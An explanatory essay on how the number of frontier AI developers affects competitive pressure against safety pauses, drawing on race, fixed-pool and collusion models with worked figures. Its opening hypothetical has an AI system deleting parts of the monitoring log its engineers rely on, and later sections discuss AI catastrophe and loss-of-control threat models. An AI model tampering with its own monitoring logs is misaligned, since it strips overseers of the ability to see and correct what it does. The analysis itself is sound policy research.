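# How the number of frontier AI developers affects competitive pressure against restraint

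## Why the number of developers might matter

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. This takes very large amounts of computing power, so far fewer organisations do it than use or adapt the results. These developers compete for customers, investors, researchers and influence with governments. Sometimes one of them has reason to slow down, because a test reveals dangerous behaviour or a system does something its makers cannot explain. A developer that slows down alone may fall behind rivals that continue. If this happens often enough, most frontier developers will eventually be ones that do not slow down.

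People disagree about whether this pressure depends on the number of developers. Some think a small field is safer, because a handful of companies or governments can watch each other and agree to hold back together. Others expect the field to grow until there are too many parties for any agreement to last. They argue that some developers publish models with open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify. Other developers use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Governments also start national projects.

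### A developer that switches off its system

Suppose four developers sell advanced AI systems, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market. Alder, which has 30%, notices that its newest system has been deleting parts of the log that engineers use to monitor it. The engineers cannot tell whether this is a harmless bug or something worse, so Alder switches the system off for three months while they find out. The other three developers have similar systems and keep theirs running.

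Alder is a frontier developer, meaning a company or state project whose best AI system is at or close to the most capable in the world. Anyone counting such developers has to decide how close is close enough, since a company six months behind the leader counts under a one-year cutoff but not under a three-month one. California uses a fixed threshold instead. Its Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "large" frontier developer must also have had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under a fixed threshold, the number of frontier developers tends to grow as computing gets cheaper, even if one company has pulled far ahead of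 the rest. The law allows for this by requiring a state department to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. Closeness to the leader is the better test for a question about competition, because customers who leave Alder care what the other systems can do.

Alder's three-month pause is an act of restraint, a choice to slow, pause or switch off the development or use of an AI system for safety reasons. A delay caused by a chip shortage would not count. During the pause, some customers move to rivals, income falls, a few researchers leave to work on running systems elsewhere, and officials seek advice on AI policy from others. Selection against restraint is the process in which developers that hold back lose customers, money, staff or influence in this way, so less restrained developers make up more of the field.

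*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI systems: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. Among developers, selection would likewise require more than a single pause: some companies must be readier to stop than others, cautious companies must tend to remain cautious, and caution must affect growth. The second condition is the least likely to hold, because a company's board can quickly drop a safety policy, whereas an animal cannot change its genes.

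### How fast shares shift

The strength of selection is how much a restrained developer loses per unit of time relative to an unrestrained one. Biologists have a convenient way to measure it. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, a study of competing cell lines, uses the rate at which the logarithm of the odds changes, where the odds are one population's share divided by the other's. If both populations grow exponentially without affecting each other, that rate equals the difference between their growth rates. For developers, let p be the combined share of the restrained ones, r their growth rate and u the growth rate of the unrestrained. Then

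ln(p / (1 − p)) at time t = ln(p / (1 − p)) at the start − s × t, where s = u − r.

If restrained developers start with half the market and their continuous growth rate is 10 percentage points a quarter below their rivals', their share falls to about 31% after eight quarters. Their odds, meaning their share divided by their rivals' share, start at 1 and shrink by a factor of e^−0.8, to about 0.45, which gives a share of 0.45 / 1.45. Other gaps in growth rate give the following shares.

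| Growth gap per quarter | Share after 4 quarters | After 8 quarters | After 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 40% | 27% |
| 10% | 40% | 31% | 12% |
| 20% | 31% | 17% | 2% |

The gap between the growth rates of restrained and unrestrained developers has to be measured as a difference per unit of time. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, warns that biologists who compare ratios of growth rates reach wrong conclusions about the strength of selection. The same mistake is possible with the AI market. If restrained developers start with half the market and grow 20% a quarter while the others grow 30%, their share falls to 31% after eight quarters. If the rates are 2% and 3%, the ratio is the same, but their share falls only to 48%.

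Under the formula, Alder's share drops from 30% to about 24% if its sales stand still during its three-month pause while its rivals' sales grow at a continuous rate of 30% a quarter. If Alder then grows as fast as the others, its share stays at 24%. A second such pause would take it to about 19% and a third to 15%. So selection against restraint requires either repeated pauses or a loss that leads to further losses, for instance because lower income buys less computing power for the next model. The growth gap may also change because developers, unlike the cell lines in the simple formula, affect each other directly. A customer who leaves one usually joins another.

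A developer can lose market share while its business thrives. Suppose restrained developers start with half the market and grow at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a quarter, while the others grow at 30%. After two years the restrained developers are almost five times as large but hold only 31% of the market. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted, dying out and surviving with an ever smaller share of the total. Influence over what the industry does next probably depends more on share than on absolute size.

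Bostrom adds that those who foresee rivals overtaking them may give up restraint in advance. Alder's directors, having seen the table above, might decide not to switch the system off at all. Restraint would then disappear without any change in market shares.

### Penalty, agreement and replacement

The number of developers could affect Alder's decision in three ways, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to argue about another.

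The penalty is what Alder loses by stopping. It depends on how easily customers can switch and how far rivals advance in the meantime. With more rivals, at least one is more likely to offer a close substitute, which raises the penalty. But if the developer with 40% of the market has a comparable system and spare capacity, Alder could lose as many customers to that company alone as it would to ten rivals.

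The number of developers may affect whether they can agree to stop together. If all four developers pause for the same three months, each forgoes income but none gains on the others, and Alder keeps its 30%. But with more developers, there are more promises to negotiate and check. Suppose each developer has a 0.9 probability of keeping its promise, whatever the others do. Four developers will then all keep their promises about 66% of the time, and ten about 35%. Real promises are not independent, because one visible breach can set off others and visible compliance can reassure doubtful developers, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

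Replacement concerns whether another developer takes the place of one that holds back. This affects what the restraint achieves, regardless of what Alder loses by it. The developers that have agreed to hold back are the coalition, and the rest are outsiders. Suppose that Alder and its three rivals form a coalition and that a fifth developer, an outsider, trails them by four months. This delay is its follower lag. If the outsider keeps its pace, a three-month pause leaves the coalition narrowly ahead. During a six-month pause, the outsider catches up after about four months, and the world gets a system much like the suspect one anyway. By the end of that pause, the outsider is about two months ahead.

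A change in the number of developers can separately affect the penalty for restraint, the difficulty of reaching agreement, and the replacement of some developers by others. A new developer with a poor product barely affects the penalty, adds one more party to any negotiation, and replaces nobody. If two coalition members merge, agreement becomes simpler, but the pressure from a strong outsider remains. When there are few developers, chance can also outweigh a modest disadvantage, as in evolutionary models of small populations.

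### Which developers to count

A raw count gives a developer with 40% of the market the same weight as one with 10%. Economists and political scientists correct for this by squaring the shares and adding them up. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) works through an industry in which one firm has 50% of sales, three have 10% each and twenty have 1% each. With shares in percent, the squares sum to 2,820, compared with 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by that sum gives the effective number of firms, which is about 3.5 in this industry of 24.

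For Alder's market, with shares written as fractions, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. They sum to 0.30, so the effective number of developers is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3. Four developers with 25% each would have an effective number of 4. Laakso and Taagepera introduced the measure in 1979 to study party systems. According to Trinity College Dublin, a figure of 4.14 means that a system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 parties of equal size.

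The two counts differ much more when small rivals enter. If six newcomers each take 1% of Alder's market, drawn from the original four developers in proportion to their size, the raw count rises from 4 to 10 while the effective number rises only from 3.3 to 3.8. It can therefore be accurate to report either that the number of developers has more than doubled or that little has changed, depending on which count is used.

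Trinity College Dublin also warns against using the effective number as a stand-in for the actual number, a warning that matters for AI. The effective number suits the penalty best of the three mechanisms, since large rivals can usually absorb more of Alder's customers than tiny ones. It suits agreement less well, because a small developer whose consent is necessary can hold up the deal as effectively as a big one. It can be plainly wrong for replacement. A newcomer with 1% of sales barely changes the effective number, but it may be able to take over all of Alder's business if its system is only weeks behind Alder's and it can find the hardware.

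The effective number can also mislead when one developer dominates. Dumont and Caulier (2005) point out that the effective number of parties is still above one when a single party holds a majority of seats and can govern alone. They propose replacing seat shares with measures of voting power. AI developers do not vote, but the problem is roughly parallel. A market split 55, 15, 15 and 15% has an effective number of 2.7, close to that of three equal companies, even though one company is larger than all the others combined. Hendrycks observes that coalitions of AI systems can keep defectors in check only as long as no single member is stronger than the rest combined.

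### Where the two views come from

Bostrom's essay contains an earlier version of the hope that a few powers might hold back together, though its subject is far from AI companies. He imagines a population of minds that run as software. Some keep up art, friendship and leisure for their own sake, while others give these up to become more productive. A country could protect the first kind at home, for instance by taxing the second, but it would then produce less than countries without such protection, and selection would act among countries instead. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" can escape this, meaning a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top and therefore no outside competitor. A singleton need not be a world government, and his list of possible forms includes "a stable alliance of leading powers".

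Bostrom's argument distinguishes between one decision-maker and more than one. Two rival powers are enough to bring selection back. Four developers under a binding agreement count as one decision-maker, but adding a capable outsider makes two. Bostrom does not claim that four parties are likelier than forty to form such an alliance; people who favour a small field add that step. The nearest support in his text is a remark about public goods. When a million people would all like something preserved, each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money elsewhere. By contrast, Alder, with 30% of the market, cannot assume that its own conduct is negligible. Bostrom also does not claim to know that harmful selection is the default course, and he grants that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent.

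The worry about having many developers draws on Hendrycks, who opens with two invented stories. In one, a single well-meaning laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to develop their own, so the laboratory's intentions shape almost all AI. Hendrycks calls this highly improbable. In the other, many companies adapt AI agents to their own ends. Agents with looser constraints do better because they have more options, and companies and countries that resist the trend lose out to those that follow it. He expects this pressure to be intense if AI systems adapt rapidly, if there are many varied ones, or if economic or international competition is fierce. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and likewise anticipates an ecosystem of competing AI systems that people may struggle to control.

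In this account, it is mainly AI systems that vary and spread. One company could release thousands of differently tuned agents, while ten companies could sell near copies of the same one. More developers therefore add to the pressure only to the extent that they bring more variety or stronger competition. The number of developers may matter little, since two sides are enough to make restraint look impossible in one of Hendrycks's examples. Commanders in a hypothetical war put the chance of losing control of autonomous weapons at 10%, and the chance of defeat at 100% if they hold back while the enemy does not.

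Hendrycks attributes a decline in AI transparency to competition. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas the abilities of large language models surprise even their makers. But deep learning also worked better, so a monopolist might well have switched to it too. This history does not settle whether the number of developers matters, because it does not compare a small field with a large one.

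Bostrom and Hendrycks propose similar remedies. Hendrycks urges companies and nations to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure, and he cites arms-control treaties as a sign that rivals can agree to limit risks. Both also describe measures that would change how much a developer loses by showing restraint, without changing the number of developers. Bostrom suggests taxes and subsidies, and Hendrycks suggests regulation modelled on that of aviation. If a law required every developer to switch off a system that tampered with its own logs, Alder would lose far less by doing so, whether there were four developers or forty, provided that the law also covered the outsiders.

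## Models of a single race with few or many developers

Economists study decisions like Alder's with games in which every developer chooses how careful to be, knowing that the others face the same choice. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Comparing the equilibrium for two developers with the one for five shows whether a larger field makes each developer less careful. Most of these models allow no binding promises and let developers choose only once, although *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each of two firms respond when the other stops.

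### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and a lot of later work extends this model. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

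The number µ is how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. When µ is 1, this can make up for the largest possible gap in capability between teams, but when µ is 4 it can make up for only a quarter of that gap. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

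Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to AI developers' real position, since developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety level by a small amount ε.

The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many teams there are. With more teams, a close rival is more likely to exist, but the two are less likely to be competing for first place, and these effects cancel when capability spreads evenly over its range. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In that case its AI is riskier by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the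 cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), and disaster risk = 1 − µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. With e = µ = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three, 80% for five and 90% for ten. With ten teams, each expects to win only one time in ten, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but taking fewer precautions improves its chances of winning as much as it would with two teams.

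The formula uses enmity and the number of teams only as a product, so four teams with enmity of 0.5 create the same risk as two teams with enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend both building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. In this version of the model, halving enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. The risk is also zero up to a threshold. If µ = 4 and e = 1, there is no risk with up to four teams, but a fifth raises it to 20%.

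### When more teams lower the risk

The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Capable teams can then afford more care, because they are likely to win anyway. In equilibrium a team with capability c chooses

s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With more teams, each one is less careful at any given level of capability. When e = 0.5, a team needs a capability of 1.5 to take full precautions if it has one rival, and 3 if it has four. But the most capable team always wins, and the top team is usually more capable in a field of five than in a field of two.

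When µ = 4, the risk of disaster is lower with five teams than with two, because the improvement in the winner outweighs the loss of care. With two teams, the winner cuts corners only when both fall below 1.5, which happens about 14% of the time. The average chance of disaster in those cases is one in three, so the total risk is about 4.7%. With five teams, the winner cuts corners when all of them fall below 3, which happens about 24% of the time. But the best of the five usually falls only a little short of 3, so the average chance of disaster in those cases is one in six, and the total risk is about 4.0%.

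When µ = 1, no team can reach a capability of 1.5, let alone 3. Every team skimps on safety, and skimps more when there are more teams, so risk rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five.

The exception is narrower than a comparison of two teams with five suggests. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the formula gives a risk of about 3.1% for three or four teams, 4.0% for five, 6.4% for six, 12.5% for seven and 34% for ten. Even when skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk at first and then raises it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow avoid knowing each other's capabilities.

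### Knowing where rivals stand

If every team knows every team's capability, only the top two affect the risk. The leader can take precautions up to a level equal to its lead divided by e. Beyond that, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Adding teams shrinks the leader's average lead, from a third of the capability range with two teams to a sixth with five, so the risk always rises. However, a team far behind the top two doesn't change the risk, which is one reason to consider how far followers lag as well as how many teams there are.

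The formulas in the paper give the following disaster risks for two teams and then five.

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 1 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 | e = 0.5, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50%, 80% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% |
| Its own capability | 67%, 83% | 56%, 72% | 4.7%, 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 67%, 83% | 42%, 67% | 12%, 27% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's position, including their own. Whether it is lower when they know only their own position or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, knowing everyone's position lowers the risk. At µ = 4 it raises the risk, and adding teams then makes the race more dangerous, whereas it makes the race slightly safer when teams know only their own position. Real developers probably fall between these two cases, since they can test a rival's released system but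 can only guess at an unreleased one.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins, and model a race between two states in which luck also affects the outcome. A state's odds of winning are exp(m × lead), where the lead is its score minus its rival's and m measures how strongly the lead affects the odds. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m = 1 and a 99% chance if m = 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

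States that discover a wide gap in their capabilities compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to overtake the leader. States that discover they are close cut back sharply on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge in highly decisive races, but safer in other races. They did not vary the number of states, but if having more states leaves the leaders closer together, openness about capabilities would more often reveal a close race.

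A two-state model can relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side relies partly on the other's precautions. With many developers, more losers have systems that could do harm, but a two-state model cannot show how fast this problem grows.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. It treats the industry's resources, such as chips and researchers, as a fixed pool, so a new developer must draw its share from the other firms. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance of catastrophe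 but delays AGI's arrival.

If an industry's 120 units of computing are split equally, two firms would have 60 each and six firms would have 20 each. In the model, each firm devotes a larger share of its computing to speed when there are six firms than when there are two. The industry therefore uses more computing for speed and less for safety, even though its total computing is unchanged. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

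In the model, achieving AGI also has a positive expected payoff for a firm only until the market reaches a critical size. Beyond that size the expected payoff is negative, but firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

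A numerical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm values winning at 10 and a catastrophe at −30, and AGI carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. A firm that built AGI alone could expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6, so it would rather that nobody built it. But if three rivals will build it regardless, staying out gives the firm −12, while joining as one of four equals gives it −10.5, provided that its entry does not change the danger. Each firm therefore prefers to race, even though all of them would prefer that nobody did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about timing: because every player suffers the catastrophe, its size does not affect when they choose to deploy.

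More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can then invest in precautions as well as speed. Above the critical size, the effect on safety reverses. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms, and Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

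An additional developer can still help if it behaves differently from the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters, partly because it encourages private firms to be more careful. Their result about larger fields concerns firms that all want to win, so it does not apply to every entrant.

### The hurdle for another month of delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of sharing a danger. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys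 every lab's business, while finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

Delay is valuable because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan measures this value as V, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard (the accumulated danger of catastrophe). In the baseline calculation, V is high when labs research quickly and falls as they slow down. Each lab slows until V falls to that lab's hurdle, so a lab with a higher hurdle stays faster.

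To find the hurdle, suppose that one of N identical labs finishes a month sooner. Gan assumes that each lab creates one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the hazard rises by V/N. In return, the lab receives its earnings sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. It also improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own at the end. The lab stops slowing down when cost and gain are equal:

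V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, so V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a rule that binds all labs to the same pace, no lab gains on another and one of them still wins the prize, so the hurdle is only r. In the baseline, r is 0.25% a month, π is 0.5 and κ is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 2.5. When three labs race, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points. The shared hazard adds 0.5 points, because a lab ignores the damage that a catastrophe would do to the other labs' businesses. Competition for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 points.

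| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Risk stops rising after four labs because the labs are already using 95% of their computing for research, the most they can use with 5% reserved for safety. The pressure on each lab continues to increase as more labs join, but it cannot raise that share further.

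These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the danger from any real company. Gan took the three labs, the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend 50% of their computing on research. The 75% in the table is therefore an assumption. The model adds the results for other numbers of labs, which depend on that starting point. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle for three labs falls from 33 to 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. If the starting risk is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs spend the assumed 50% on research.

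The formula's split between the prize and the shared hazard also can't be read directly as a split of the risk. If arriving early no longer helped to win the prize, three racing labs would face a 12% risk instead of 75%. If the labs still competed for the prize but counted the whole hazard from their own research, the risk would be 33%. Each change has a large effect because the two pressures multiply each other. Averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two pressures, competition for the prize explains 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule, or 44% with the lower starting risk.

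### Whether each new lab adds danger

Gan's main result depends on the assumption that each of N labs creates one Nth of the hazard. This assumption is odd because it implies that when a fourth lab arrives, the other three become less dangerous at any given pace. Gan uses it to isolate the effect of competition on the labs' choices and does not claim that real labs work this way.

In an alternative version, each lab's hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so a lab has no reason to worry less about its own contribution as the field grows. With the baseline numbers, the formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. The pressure on each lab barely changes, and it declines slightly beyond three labs because each lab expects to win less of the prize when there are more competitors.

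In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total risk still rises with each added lab because there are more places where something can go wrong, even if each lab is no more reckless. Evidence that risk grows with the number of developers therefore does not by itself show that competition made any of them less careful.

### One cautious lab, or complete publication

Gan also calculates what happens when one of three labs slows down alone. All three start by spending 50% of their computing on research, with a risk of 75%.

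| Research share of the cautious lab | Response of the other two | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Restraint by one lab achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every lab. Part of that benefit comes from the other labs slowing down in response. UChicago Harris describes a stronger version of this effect in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If a company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

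In Gan's model, rivals may respond to one lab's caution by slowing down or speeding up. When a cautious lab falls behind, its rivals expect a larger share of the prize. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but a head start may also improve their chances by more than before. For small changes from an equal start with N labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a lab's business. With two labs, any prize is enough. The threshold is 3 times the rest of the business with three labs, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five. If the prize is worth less than that, rivals speed up. A larger field therefore makes it less likely that one lab's caution will spread to the others. This effect is separate from how much the cautious lab loses.

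A promise by all the labs to slow down would not hold in this model, because each would gain by breaking it. Requiring labs to devote more computing to safety would not remove that incentive. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and risk would fall only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4%. Gan applies this reasoning to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

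With any number of labs, the race disappears if every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. All labs then advance together, so none can get ahead in the competition for the prize by moving faster. One lab's research also changes the whole industry's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion. The lab therefore weighs the full hazard against the full benefit of arriving sooner, and its hurdle falls to r, as it does under a common rule.

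Complete and immediate publication is a demanding condition. A lab that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, and a lab that keeps some research private can use that research to compete. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without sharing their own. Releasing a trained model's weights discloses much less than publishing a lab's current research would, so this result has little bearing on existing open-weight models.

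### What stays fixed when another developer arrives

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that a race is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer as more join. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion from the fixed-pool model, which Polborn later co-wrote. In the 2025 paper, players choose how few restrictions to put on their systems. Systems with fewer restrictions are stronger and more likely to win, but below some unknown level of restriction, a system destroys everyone, including players whose own systems were safe.

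In this model, a small relaxation of the rules improves a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N². This fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. But the harm from a catastrophe hardly shrinks as the number of players grows. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". In an example where strength counts heavily and each player values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 42% for two players, 39% for three, 32% for five and 21% for ten.

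Polborn's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because any player in Polborn's model can cause the disaster, so even a likely loser has to consider the danger it creates. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause it, so a team that expects to lose has little to fear from its own carelessness.

| Model | What stays fixed as developers join | Effect of more developers |
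|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The range of skill, and the rule that only the winner can cause a disaster | Usually more risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | More speed and more risk |
| Gan, main version | The industry's total hazard at a given pace, and each lab's computing | More pressure on each lab and more risk |
| Gan, alternative version | Each lab's hazard at a given pace, and its computing | Little change in pressure, but more total risk |
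| Polborn | One danger level for all, and the ambition of the most reckless player | Less risk beyond two players |

Polborn's result is the most reassuring about having many developers, but it depends on two favourable assumptions, one of which is that all systems become dangerous at the same level. If five players are equally lax about safety, either all their systems are safe or all are unsafe, so the extra players add no new chances of an accident. But separate laboratories can make separate mistakes, and Gan's alternative version shows how these can raise total risk even when nobody becomes more reckless.

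The other assumption is that newcomers are no more eager to win than the most eager existing player. Polborn shows that the most eager player alone determines how much restraint the whole field can sustain, since everyone else loosens their rules to match. The five players in the example above face a risk of 32%, but if one of them valued winning 0.3 times as much as avoiding a catastrophe, instead of 0.1 times, the formula would give 58%. That is higher than the 42% for two ordinary players. A larger field is more likely to include such a player. Polborn also considers only the safest equilibrium, while acknowledging that there is always another in which everyone is as reckless as possible.

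Whether newcomers bring their own resources may change over time. If chip factories are working at full capacity, a new developer mostly takes chips that others would have used, as in the fixed-pool model. A government that builds its own factories and power stations adds to the total, which is closer to Gan's assumption. Neither model covers a newcomer that gets most of its capability by copying others and needs few resources to compete.

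These differences matter for a regulator that can influence the number of developers. If one of three labs shut down, risk would fall from 75% to 53% in Gan's main calculation but rise from 39% to 42% in Polborn's example. If a second lab also shut down, the remaining lab would have no rival to beat, and risk would fall in both, to about 6% in Gan's calculation and to zero in Polborn's example.

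## Models of whether an agreement to hold back can last

Most of the race models above let developers choose only once, so nobody can respond if one of them breaks a promise to slow down. Real developers face the same rivals for years. If one breaks an agreement today, the others may stop holding back tomorrow, and this prospect can sustain the agreement without a court or regulator. Economists have worked out the conditions under which such agreements last among firms that fix prices. Members of a price-fixing agreement and members of an agreement to pause AI development are both tempted to profit from the others' restraint, although price-fixing harms customers and a pause may protect them.

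### The gain from cheating and the loss that follows

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) starts with firms that make the same product at the same cost. Suppose five such firms keep their prices high and together earn 100 a month, or 20 each. If one undercuts the others slightly, it takes every customer and earns 100 that month. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. The firm that undercut the others gains an extra 80 once and loses 20 in every later month.

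The outcome depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a firm gives to next month's income relative to this month's. Keeping the agreement is worth 20 × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 20/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 100. With N firms, keeping the agreement pays if

1/(N(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The critical discount factor is the lowest weight a firm can place on future gains and still do better by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. It rises with the number of firms because each firm then has more customers to take from rivals and a smaller share of the joint profit to lose.

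By the same formula, an agreement can last among at most 1/(1 − δ) firms. At δ = 0.9, the limit is ten firms. At δ = 0.6, it is only two, since three firms would need a δ of about 0.67.

Large groups can sustain cooperation more easily when firms compete by choosing how much to produce than when they compete on price, because a firm that cheats cannot take the whole market at once. Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and two firms could jointly earn 36. Each earns 18 by cooperating, 20.25 by cheating, and 16 once cooperation ends. A firm that cheats therefore gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in each later round, which gives a critical discount factor of 2.25/4.25, or 0.53. For N firms, the critical discount factor is (N + 1)²/(N² + 6N + 1).

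| Firms | Critical discount factor, price competition | Critical discount factor, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

At δ = 0.9, the second formula allows 33 firms instead of ten. It is probably the better guide when computing power is scarce, because a developer that breaks a pause would not have enough chips to serve all its rivals' customers.

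Unequal shares make agreement harder. In the price-cutting model, a firm with share s of the joint profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s. If Alder and its three rivals divided the gains according to their market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the smallest would need 0.9, the same as each firm in a market of ten equal firms, whereas four equal firms would each need only 0.75. The effective number of developers, 3.3, therefore understates the difficulty, although the larger developers could reduce it by giving the smallest a bigger share of the gains. Ivaldi and colleagues add that unequal shares usually reflect differences in cost or quality, which also make collusion harder.

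### Detection and the end of the race

A round lasts as long as it takes others to notice cheating and respond. With an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is 0.992 if this takes a month and 0.909 if it takes a year. Under the price-cutting formula, an agreement can then last with up to 126 firms in the first case and 11 in the second, so ordinary impatience hardly limits the size of the group.

An agreement to hold back is harder to sustain when the race may soon end for good, because a firm that breaks it has less expected future income to lose. Multiplying the discount factor by the chance that the race continues to the next round accounts for this. The table shows the largest group of firms that can sustain an agreement at a 10% interest rate.

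| Time to detect cheating | Race never ends | 50% chance of ending within a year | 90% chance of ending within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 126 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 months | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 months | 21 | 3 | None |
| 12 months | 11 | None | None |

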